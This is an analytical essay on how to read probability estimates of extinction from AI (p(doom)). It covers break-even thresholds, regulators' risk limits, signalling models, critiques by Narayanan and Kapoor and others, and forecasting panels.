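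Cheney's rule requires much more than the break-even rule does. In the AI example, a 1% chance of extinction justifies spending up to 8 million lives' worth on the safety rules. Treating that chance as a certainty raises the limit a hundredfold, to 800 million. If a government faced a hundred unrelated threats with a 1% chance each, it would have to respond to all of them as certainties, although on average only one would be real. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration did not do this.

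In Mueller and Stewart's analysis, whether security spending is worth its cost can depend on whether the yearly chance of an attack is 1% or 5%. By 2009 the United States was spending $75 billion more per year on homeland security than before the September 11 attacks, and they generously assumed that this extra spending removed 45% of the risk. If the only danger were a nuclear explosion at New York's Grand Central Terminal, with losses of $5 trillion, the spending would break even at a chance of about 3.3% a year. It would produce a net gain of $38 billion at 5% a year and a net loss of $53 billion at 1%. A cheaper programme aimed only at nuclear terrorism could still be worth its cost at 1%, and Mueller and Stewart recommend that people who fear such an attack spend the money on that.

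### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. According to a critical review by Fodor (2020), about ten percentage points of that come from "unaligned" AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue what people want. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's caveat that the numbers are meant "to show the right order of magnitude", and warns that readers could still anchor on them too strongly. Ord thought each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, so his 10% stands for anything from about 3% to 30%. The whole range is far above the break-even point in the example.

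Ord also made the threshold argument. He wrote that the risk from AI should be a key global priority whether it is 1 in 10, as he estimated, or 1 in 100, as a more sceptical reader might think. He added that it doesn't take very much evidence to move someone from one figure to the other. Moving from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 multiplies the odds by 11, from 1:99 to 1:9.

Yet he treated the number as an estimate as well as a threshold. He started from experts' rough view that AI has an even chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. If all the danger comes from such AI, his 10% implies a one-in-five chance of catastrophe once somebody builds it. He would not have needed this reasoning just to say that the danger deserves attention.

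Ord also used his numbers to compare dangers. Steven Stern, a data scientist whose article WhatsNew2Day reposted, lists Ord's estimates of the chance of human extinction as one in a million from an asteroid, one in a thousand from climate change and one in ten from AI. Stern suggests reading them as a ranking, since nobody can check whether they are well calibrated. But some of Ord's conclusions depend on the size of the risks, not only on their ranking. One is his claim that humanity now faces unprecedented existential risk, which Fodor criticises. A total risk of 0.2% could justify action and still fall well short of supporting that claim.

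### What regulators accept

Safety regulators set limits far below 10%. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, gives its limits as a chance of death per year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the limit in American aviation applies to each hour of flight.

| Risk | Limit |
|---|---|
| A worker's death, in Britain | 1 in 1,000 a year |
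| Death of a member of the public from an activity imposed on them, in Britain | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| An accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site, in Britain | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| A failure that prevents an aircraft from flying and landing safely, in the United States | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |

Some limits are relative. The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, wants possible accidents at a plant to add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people nearby already face.

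A 10% chance of extinction within ten years, the lower bound of Hubinger's figure, means a risk of death from AI of about 1% a year for everyone alive. That is a hundred times HSE's limit for the public and ten times its limit for workers. HSE puts the risk of dying from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, at about 1% a year, so AI would roughly double it.

HSE normally considers a risk above its limits unacceptable, whatever the benefits. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors that companies must reduce such a risk almost regardless of cost. Below the limits, a company has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and HSE expects it to spend more the closer the risk is to the limit. For risks below 1 in a million a year, HSE usually asks for little more than good practice.

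A 1% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is also above HSE's limit for risk to the public. HSE's scheme would therefore put 1% and 10% in the same category, as does reading both figures as claims that the danger deserves action.

HSE can check many of its figures against recorded deaths. In the late 1990s, for example, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year. No regulator has comparable records for AI extinction, which weakens the comparison. HSE also calls its limits guidelines and says they "rarely bite", because public concern usually forces companies to do better.

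There is no agreed limit on risk for AI either. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies did not seem to have decided how likely and how severe a harm they would accept. Instead, the companies had set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model requires extra safeguards. Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk limits to help set these thresholds, but not as the sole basis for decisions, because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable. They also feared that firm limits would tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates.

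Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes capability thresholds as the usual approach. It adds that many companies look at how much a model raises the risk above a baseline, which differs between companies. A researcher who says "10%" therefore cannot mean that AI exceeds the official limit, and listeners have to supply a limit themselves.

### The statement without a number

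On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat lowering the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The statement contained no probability. The signatories included Hinton, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

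Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign the statement alongside someone who put it at 50%. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that he had kept it short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, as HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports. The statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that it can be difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organisers said in the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* that they hoped to make the subject more acceptable in public debate.

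The Board of National Estimates had also agreed on a sentence in 1951 while its members disagreed about the odds, but that sentence was meant to convey how likely an attack was. The 2023 statement is about priorities, so its signatories could agree on its content without agreeing on a probability. Kent wanted an unmodified "possible" to work similarly, alerting planners without giving odds. The signatories may still have disagreed about what a global priority requires, since one could have had a research budget in mind and another a treaty.

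The statement complicates the threshold reading because it shows that experts can say the danger deserves action without giving a number. This suggests that those who do give one want to convey something more. They might want to report a credence, or they might think that people find "10%" harder to ignore than "a global priority".

### How a number can become a signal

A number can also acquire a meaning by convention. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis discussed the legend of Paul Revere, in which a man in a Boston church tower hangs lanterns to tell Revere how the British troops are coming. One lantern means by land and two mean by sea. The opposite code would work equally well if each man expected the other to use it. "Ten percent" could come to mean "serious enough to act on" in the same way. If only people in AI laboratories share this convention, they will understand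 one another but mislead everyone else.

In the legend, Revere and the man in the tower want the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a speaker knows more than the listener and wants a somewhat different response, the speaker will in effect report only a range that contains the truth. The paper is not about AI, so the following example is only an illustration.

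Suppose a researcher knows exactly how serious the danger from AI is, measured by a number *s* between 0 and 1. The government considers every value of *s* equally likely. It chooses a response *y* and wants it to match *s*, so its loss is (*y* − *s*)². The researcher wants a response 0.05 stronger, so her loss is (*y* − *s* − 0.05)².

Exact reports cannot last, because if the government believed them, the researcher would say 0.35 when *s* was 0.30. The government would learn to subtract 0.05, which would give her a reason to add more. Reports that use a few broad categories can last, because moving up a whole category would produce a much stronger response than she wants.

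The government's best response to a category is the category's midpoint. At the boundary between two categories, the researcher must be indifferent between reporting one or the other, or she would move the boundary. Her ideal response there is 0.05 above the boundary, so that point must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower category has length *d* and the upper one has length *e*, the halfway point is (*e* − *d*)/4 above the boundary. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *e* = *d* + 0.2, so each category is 0.2 longer than the one below it.

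Three categories fit if *d* + (*d* + 0.2) + (*d* + 0.4) = 1, which gives *d* ≈ 0.13. Four don't fit, because 4*d* + 1.2 = 1 would make *d* negative.

| Message | Seriousness of the danger | Government's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The labels are arbitrary. The researcher could say "2%", "10%" and "50%" instead of "low", "middle" and "high", and a government that understood her would learn from "10%" only that the danger was in the middle category. (The boundaries measure seriousness, so 0.13 does not mean a 13% chance of extinction.)

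The more the response the researcher wants differs from the one the government wants, the less she can convey. She can convey at most seven categories if she wants a response 0.01 stronger than the government does, at most two if the difference is 0.1, and nothing if it is 0.25 or more. An audience that thinks researchers badly want to alarm it will therefore learn little from their numbers. Even if the difference is 0.05, the government might ignore everything she says, and she would then have no reason to choose her words carefully.

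*How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) shows that a speaker can sometimes inform listeners in public when she could not inform them in private. For example, a researcher might be tempted to exaggerate the danger to a minister and understate it to an investor. If both hear the same statement, the two temptations partly cancel out.

Stern argues that an estimate in a public argument needn't be well calibrated as long as it has the right psychological effect. He thinks one in six works well because people might ignore one in 100 and panic at one in three. But in the safety rules example, a 1% chance was more than enough to justify acting, so a researcher who believed 1% and expected the public to ignore it would have a motive to say "10%". Stern offers no evidence that Ord or anyone else has done this.

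The model explains how "10%" could be a coarse signal even from someone who knows the danger exactly, but it isn't evidence that the figure is such a signal. Researchers don't know the danger exactly, and ordinary rounding could make their numbers just as coarse. The model also leaves out many people's dislike of lying, which makes exact reports more believable.

### When the size matters after all

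The safety rules in the example imposed a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. If that burden were equivalent to losing 20 million lives instead of 1 million, the break-even probability would rise to 2.5%, so a 10% chance of catastrophe would still justify the rules but a 1% chance would not. People who agree that AI companies should test their models may therefore disagree about a long worldwide halt, which would impose a far greater burden. A speaker who uses a small probability to mean that the danger is "large enough to act on" has to say which action they have in mind.

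Some precautions are dangerous themselves. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that delays and costs from airport security lead enough travellers to drive instead of fly to cause 500 or more extra road deaths a year. A measure against AI might likewise add a risk *q* of some other disaster that kills everyone, perhaps by giving an advantage to less careful developers. The measure is then worth taking only if

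(*p* × *r* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

If *r* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.5%, a 10% chance of extinction gives an expected saving of 40 million lives before costs, while a 1% chance gives an expected loss of 32 million. The size of *L* can't settle whether to act, because everyone's life is at stake either way. Mueller and Stewart quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier's complaint that worst-case thinking can support "any position or its opposite". For example, it can support closing a nuclear power plant because the plant could melt down, or keeping it open because without it a country could run short of power and collapse.

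Restricting AI would also mean giving up some of its benefits, though people disagree about how much would be lost. A commenter on Hanania's article thought that an AI able to cure all diseases would also be much more likely to be able to kill everyone. On this view, much of the chance that people survive comes from futures in which AI never becomes that powerful, so restricting it would give up less than optimists think.

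Listeners also differ in how they weigh money against lives. HSE guidance, now withdrawn, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that rate, a programme costing £100 billion would have to prevent about 60,000 deaths to break even. If it cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, it would break even if that risk was 0.008% to begin with.

But Mueller and Stewart cite experts who thought that $2 billion spent on immunisation and nutrition could save more than 1.5 million lives, at about $1,300 each. If the £100 billion could instead save a life for every £1,000, the programme would have to save more than 100 million lives on average to be the better choice, and its break-even probability would be 12.5%. Such cheap opportunities would run out long before £100 billion was spent, so the true break-even probability should be lower. Still, one minister could reasonably hear "10%"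 as a thousand times more than enough and another as barely enough. HSE acknowledges that its limits reflect people's values, and that what is tolerable may differ between societies and between peace and war.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

If the stakes are large enough, the break-even rule can justify acting on almost any probability. Suppose *L* includes a million billion people who might live in the future. The safety rules, with their original toll of 1 million lives, would then break even at 1 in 100 million, so even the college graduates' median answer of 1 in 30 million would justify them. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over.

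Extending regulatory limits far enough leads to a similar problem. Under HSE's withdrawn guidance, the acceptable frequency of an accident falls in proportion to the number of people it would kill. If the limit is 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths, it would be 1 in 800 billion a year for 8 billion deaths. HSE never intended its limits for such cases, and nobody could show that a new technology met a limit this low.

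Mueller and Stewart say that multiplying a huge loss by a tiny probability is not a mistake in itself, but they fault how people use the result. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well. Ord puts the chance of extinction by an asteroid within a century at one in a million, while a 2022 calculation that Stern cites, based on craters on the Moon, puts it at about one in 300 million. A defence that removed a tenth of the risk would save 800 expected lives on Ord's figure and about three on the other. If the same money could save 100 lives elsewhere, the defence would be worth building on Ord's figure but not on the other.

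This objection is much weaker against claims that the chance of AI catastrophe is 1% or 10%. Both figures are well above the 0.125% needed to justify the safety rules, even if we count only people alive today.

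## The dispute over whether catastrophe percentages should be used

Applying a threshold requires a probability to compare with it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any current estimate of the probability of AI extinction, whether 0.01% or 10%. They argued this in a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they republished in October 2026.

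Narayanan and Kapoor begin by supposing that they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. People would ask for their evidence before worrying. A probability has no authority of its own, but people tend to trust one more than a verbal judgement because most probabilities come from some tested method. Unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race, a government that limits people's freedom because of a forecast has to explain the forecast, and it can only pass on the explanation that the forecaster gave. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of such a limit is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would be costly for some companies and not for others.

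### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability. One is to count past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, known as a *reference class*, and its estimate might change by 20% if it chose a different group. The choice is harder for political events. No country had left the euro before 2015, but Tetlock points out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. For extinction by AI, people have tried using extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

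Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a theory. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Scientists can do something similar for asteroids. They can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but this has no bearing on whether people could control the system.

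That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph of the results. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the forecasters' written reasons were the same sort of speculation that anyone might offer. In one scenario, AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity.

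### Whether a track record could help

People might trust a forecaster who can't explain a number if her earlier forecasts were good. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody could tell from even a good record whether she exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. The probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability, but G never goes below 1%, so G would give 1% to a one-in-a-million danger. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than G.

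The number is so large because F and G answer *different* questions, and luck in which events happen swamps the tiny difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out. They would disagree only about events with a true chance *p* below 1%, where F's expected advantage is (0.01 − *p*)². Averaged over all questions, this comes to 0.01³/3, and the variance of the difference between their scores is about 0.01⁴/3. F would have a 95% chance of being ahead after

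1.645² × (0.01⁴/3) / (0.01³/3)² ≈ 81,000

questions, about 800 of them on the rare events. That is still a lot, but it is far from a trillion. Checking only G's forecasts of 1% takes fewer still. If 300 independent events to which G gave 1% all failed to happen, the chance of such a run from a well-calibrated forecaster would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

A forecaster's track record can reveal that she overestimates the probability of rare events in general, but it can't show that her forecast of extinction by AI is sound, because someone who is good at forecasting rare storms and election upsets may know nothing useful about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point too. We would not believe an excellent election forecaster who predicted an alien landing without giving any evidence.

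Critics also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. Some scoring rules also push estimates up, because a forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Such rules also reward forecasters for stating the mean of the values they consider possible. If a forecaster considers 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally plausible, she should say 3.4%, although the middle value is 0.1%.

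Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they find these less persuasive and leave them out because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict AI. A reader commented that the uncertainty applies to both sides. This is a good objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, and that forecast suffers from the same lack of past cases and theory.

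### What they are not claiming

In a note to the 2026 version, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the main effect of p(doom) is to launder "vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". They do not accuse forecasters of intending to mislead. They think it is good to use numbers in most forecasts, and Narayanan advises an expert forecasting panel. They want officials to realise that p(doom) estimates, unlike almost all other numbers officials see, don't come from a validated method. They are not trying to persuade safety researchers to stop giving probabilities.

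They don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to one-off events, or to companies and academics estimating the probability that AI causes human extinction. They also want governments to address the risk, but only through policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

They think people mostly use the estimates to signal that some experts consider the risk significant, which is close to the threshold and marker readings. If that is a number's only purpose, they would rather people said so in words. They strongly disagree with the 2023 statement on extinction, which had no number, but call it "admirably blunt".

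Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) goes further and objects that no observation could show a p(doom) to be mistaken. By contrast, when the merchant John Graunt used parish records in 1662 to estimate that about 36 in 100 London children died before their sixth birthday, anyone could have used the same records to show that double that figure was wrong. The essay also borrows the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that people who state a personal credence still face the problem of reference classes. They have to decide whether to treat human extinction from AI as a case of technology going wrong or of a species dying out, and the two lead to different estimates.

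The objection that these percentages cannot be falsified would apply equally to a 30% forecast of rain, which one wet day does not refute, though a weather forecaster does have a record to check. Evidence can also bear on the risk of extinction from AI without settling it. If a method for controlling AI failed in tests, that should raise most people's estimates, although nobody can say by how much.

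### What forecasts are for

Harford asks what people want from a forecast of doom. Many predictions are small talk, like predicting that a football team will win a cup. Others attract attention or build a reputation. The early economic forecaster Roger Babson had little success applying Newton's ideas to the economy, but he heavily advertised the forecasts that came true. A prediction can even save the forecaster's life. When Louis XI of France was planning to execute his astrologer, he asked the astrologer to predict when he himself would die, and the astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king.

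Some people use forecasts to make decisions, but Harford doubts that an accurate number is enough. He describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but had not seriously asked whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast could have left the company making the wrong machines. Likewise, a government that knew the exact chance of extinction would still not know which systems to regulate.

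The story of the astrologer comes from *Prophecy* (2026), a book by the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz. Her main concern is what predictions let people do to others. She told The Irish Times that frightened people may give power to those who don't deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety. The executives who make decisions about AI are gambling mostly with other people's lives. In her view, a prophecy makes the future look settled, when people create that future.

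Her warning applies to any frightening prediction, with or without a percentage. Coxon gave no number when he said AI could kill everyone, and his post had far more views than Hubinger's. Véliz thinks predictions vary widely because "we are clueless", but she also thinks the superforecasters' 0.38% is probably closer to the truth than the higher estimates.

### Objections from people who worry about AI

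Some of the people most worried about extinction dislike p(doom) too. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces Yudkowsky's complaints. The number doesn't specify what people will do about the danger, and people with the same number can have completely different ideas of how AI will develop. Most people have no training in calibration, and forcing a rough intuition into a number may distort the intuition. He also complains that the number has become "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think calmly about the questions that should determine it.

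In the same post, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda explains why he refused to give an interviewer his number. He was not very confident in it, and he thought the habit of asking for quick estimates falsely suggests they matter.

King calls p(doom) a shibboleth, a word that shows which group the speaker belongs to. People who fear extinction celebrate when a powerful person uses it, and their opponents mock it. He also thinks it persuades nobody, because most people find both explicit probabilities and extinction by AI odd, and hearing the two together makes it easy to reject both. He would first get people used to percentages in harmless settings, for example by saying "60% I'll go to the party tonight". He admits that all this is speculation based mostly on arguments on Twitter.

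A reader of King's post defended the numbers by pointing out that many people had dismissed worries about the far future as a kind of mathematical blackmail, much like Pascal's mugging, so it helped to say that the probability was *not* minuscule. King answered that "bad things are likely" would do this as well as "bad things are 50% likely". That works for someone who believes 50%, but someone who believes 10% can't call the catastrophe likely, and calling it "unlikely" would bring back the suspicion of blackmail.

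### The case for stating a number

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the fullest defence in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Suppose engineers conclude that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. Reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely, but to different degrees. To express these differences in words, the engineers would need a long list of phrases that everyone understood the same way. Whole percentages provide a hundred levels that people already know how to rank, and space agencies would plan differently for 5% and 25%.

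Alexander denies that people who give a number are claiming to know more than they do. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin you know is biased if you have no idea which way. In his view, 50% describes the balance between the outcomes, not how much anyone knows about them. Similarly, an expert and a teenager can both answer "I'm not sure" about God. If you want to know how much thought is behind an answer, you can ask, which is reasonable in a conversation but not possible for someone who reads "10%" in a headline.

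Alexander also explains what sets a good forecaster's number apart, using the forecasting team Samotsvety as his example. The team is well calibrated, other good forecasters reach similar numbers, its estimates change sensibly with the news, and traders who rely on them do better than those who guess. If someone insists that a one-off event can't have a real probability, Alexander offers to call the number a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. He puts the chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100 at 20%.

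Forecasts of AI extinction lack most of these advantages. Nobody can score them, and good forecasters don't agree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried ones put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Cosmos Institute objects that "shmrobability" lets people call a number a rough guide and still multiply it by billions of lives. It argues that they shouldn't do this unless the number meets the standards of other figures used in policy.

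The complaint about how people use the numbers is fair, but words would have made the disagreement harder to see. All 22 participants could have called the catastrophe "unlikely", and nobody would have known that the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of 167. Even a careless "50%" from someone who hasn't defined doom rules out a belief of 1%. "I'm worried" is compatible with either belief, although it has the advantage that nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

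Alexander's argument about AI itself is less convincing. He writes that if you knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world, you would have to say 50%. People reject that figure because they do know something, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world, and he wants them to say what probability they reach from what they know. But total ignorance gives 50% only if there are two possible outcomes. If there are three, say extinction, permanent loss of control and neither, each gets a third. He is right, though, that anyone who finds 50% absurdly high has begun to make an estimate.

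Decisions also force people to make estimates, stated or not. A minister who rejects a safety law because extinction is too unlikely has put the probability below the level at which she would support the law. Even Narayanan and Kapoor imply a limit when they say that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist, which puts that limit at roughly 0.015%. Cosmos Institute replies that governments prepare for pandemics without a headline probability, by funding several approaches, preferring cheap, reversible steps and watching for observable harms. That can work well, but someone still has to decide how much to spend on pandemics and how much on AI.

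### Forecasts of smaller disasters

One response to the critics is to forecast events that people will be able to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers given in May and June 2026 by the panel that Narayanan advises. Panelists estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median was 62% among AI experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The experts and superforecasters gave an even chance that such an event, if it happens at all, happens by 2035.

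The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Some answers assumed slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The medians without either assumption come from a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek.

| Group and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
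| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The superforecasters gave the smaller disaster a higher probability than the experts did, but gave the catastrophe less than half the experts' probability. If AI causes an accident that kills 50 people in 2033, the superforecasters will have made the better forecast about the smaller disaster, but this will hardly show that they were right about the catastrophe.

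The accident would not change the experts' estimate much either. Any AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would also meet the definition of the smaller disaster. Going by the medians, learning that at least one of these smaller disasters will happen by 2050 raises the chance of a catastrophe by then from 2% to 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%.

Accurate forecasts across a series of disasters of increasing size would be more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which produced the forecasts that Harford quotes, is based on this idea. Every week, several AI models search the web, estimate the risks and give brief reasons. If they predicted disasters with a thousand deaths ten times as often as these happened, we would have grounds to distrust their forecasts of larger disasters too. Accurate forecasts of smaller disasters would be most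 useful for judging the forecasts of larger ones where both share a cause, such as AI systems that evade human control. But the panel expected the smaller disasters to come mainly from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks.

AI forecasters are very good at ordinary questions. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that two of them took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in September 2026. But Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists kinds of questions on which they are still unproven. A forecast of human extinction from AI by 2050 falls into two of these kinds, because it is both a long-range forecast and a forecast of AI progress, which both humans and machines have kept underestimating.

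For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions meant to connect opinions about AI risk with events that people can check. If a worried researcher and a sceptic agree beforehand that some event would change their minds, they will learn more from that event than from counting accidents.

Two panels have made forecasts that can soon be checked. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, defined as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. They surely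 overlap, so the total is probably lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a one-in-four chance that their smaller disaster, if it happens, comes by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance overall of such a disaster by then. The MIT definition is broader in some ways, but a few years without such events would count against the higher figures.

Even forecasters who define events this carefully can be careless with other people's estimates. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) says Amodei gave a 25% chance of "human extinction" within the next few decades, and contrasts this with the 2% by 2050 from the institute's experts. Amodei actually gave 25% as the chance of things going "really, really badly", and he set no deadline.

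### Other ways to state the risk

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 14% if companies carry on as they are and 2% under a strict treaty, and the chance of such a treaty at one in three. Her overall figure is ⅓ × 2% + ⅔ × 14% = 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% whatever governments do would give the same number, but only the researcher has a reason to want the treaty.

Yudkowsky complains that p(doom) ignores what people do, which amounts to asking for *conditional chances*, each of which assumes a particular course of action. The post that reprints his remarks recommends at least separating the chance of doom "if we build superintelligence soon" with present techniques from the overall chance. One commenter warned that people would quote the first figure as if it were the second. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised another difficulty, that of deciding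 what counts as doing nothing. With an asteroid, it means letting it fall, but AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway because customers want products that work.

A range, such as 5% to 20%, shows that the speaker is unsure. In the experiment that Mandel and Irwin cite, numerical ranges led to better agreement between readers than phrases did. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warned that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. A range may not change a decision that can't wait. A person who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19% should act as if it were 10%. But she should also pay for research that could tell her which it is, which someone who is sure of 10% has no reason to do.

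Some evidence supports comparing risks. When the college graduates switched from percentages to "1 in X", their estimates fell sharply, but the ratio of AI risk to total risk hardly changed. People may therefore be able to rank dangers even if they can't estimate how likely each one is. The median expert on the 2026 panel attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, assuming rapid progress. A minister could use this to divide a budget between AI and other threats, but not to decide how large the budget should be.

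The remaining option is to give *reasons without numbers*. Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" they think would prevent extinction. The answers would be more useful to a legislator than a percentage, but commenters found the question hard to interpret. It is unclear whose policy is meant, and no policy can rule out extinction, so respondents would need to know whether to aim for a remaining risk of 10% or 1%. For a general audience, King suggests sentences such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." That is easy to understand, but listeners could take the odds to be almost anything.

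No published experiment seems to have compared how people understand these forms in talk of AI extinction. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by writing the same belief in each form, showing each version to a different group, and asking readers what the speaker believes and what she wants a government to do.
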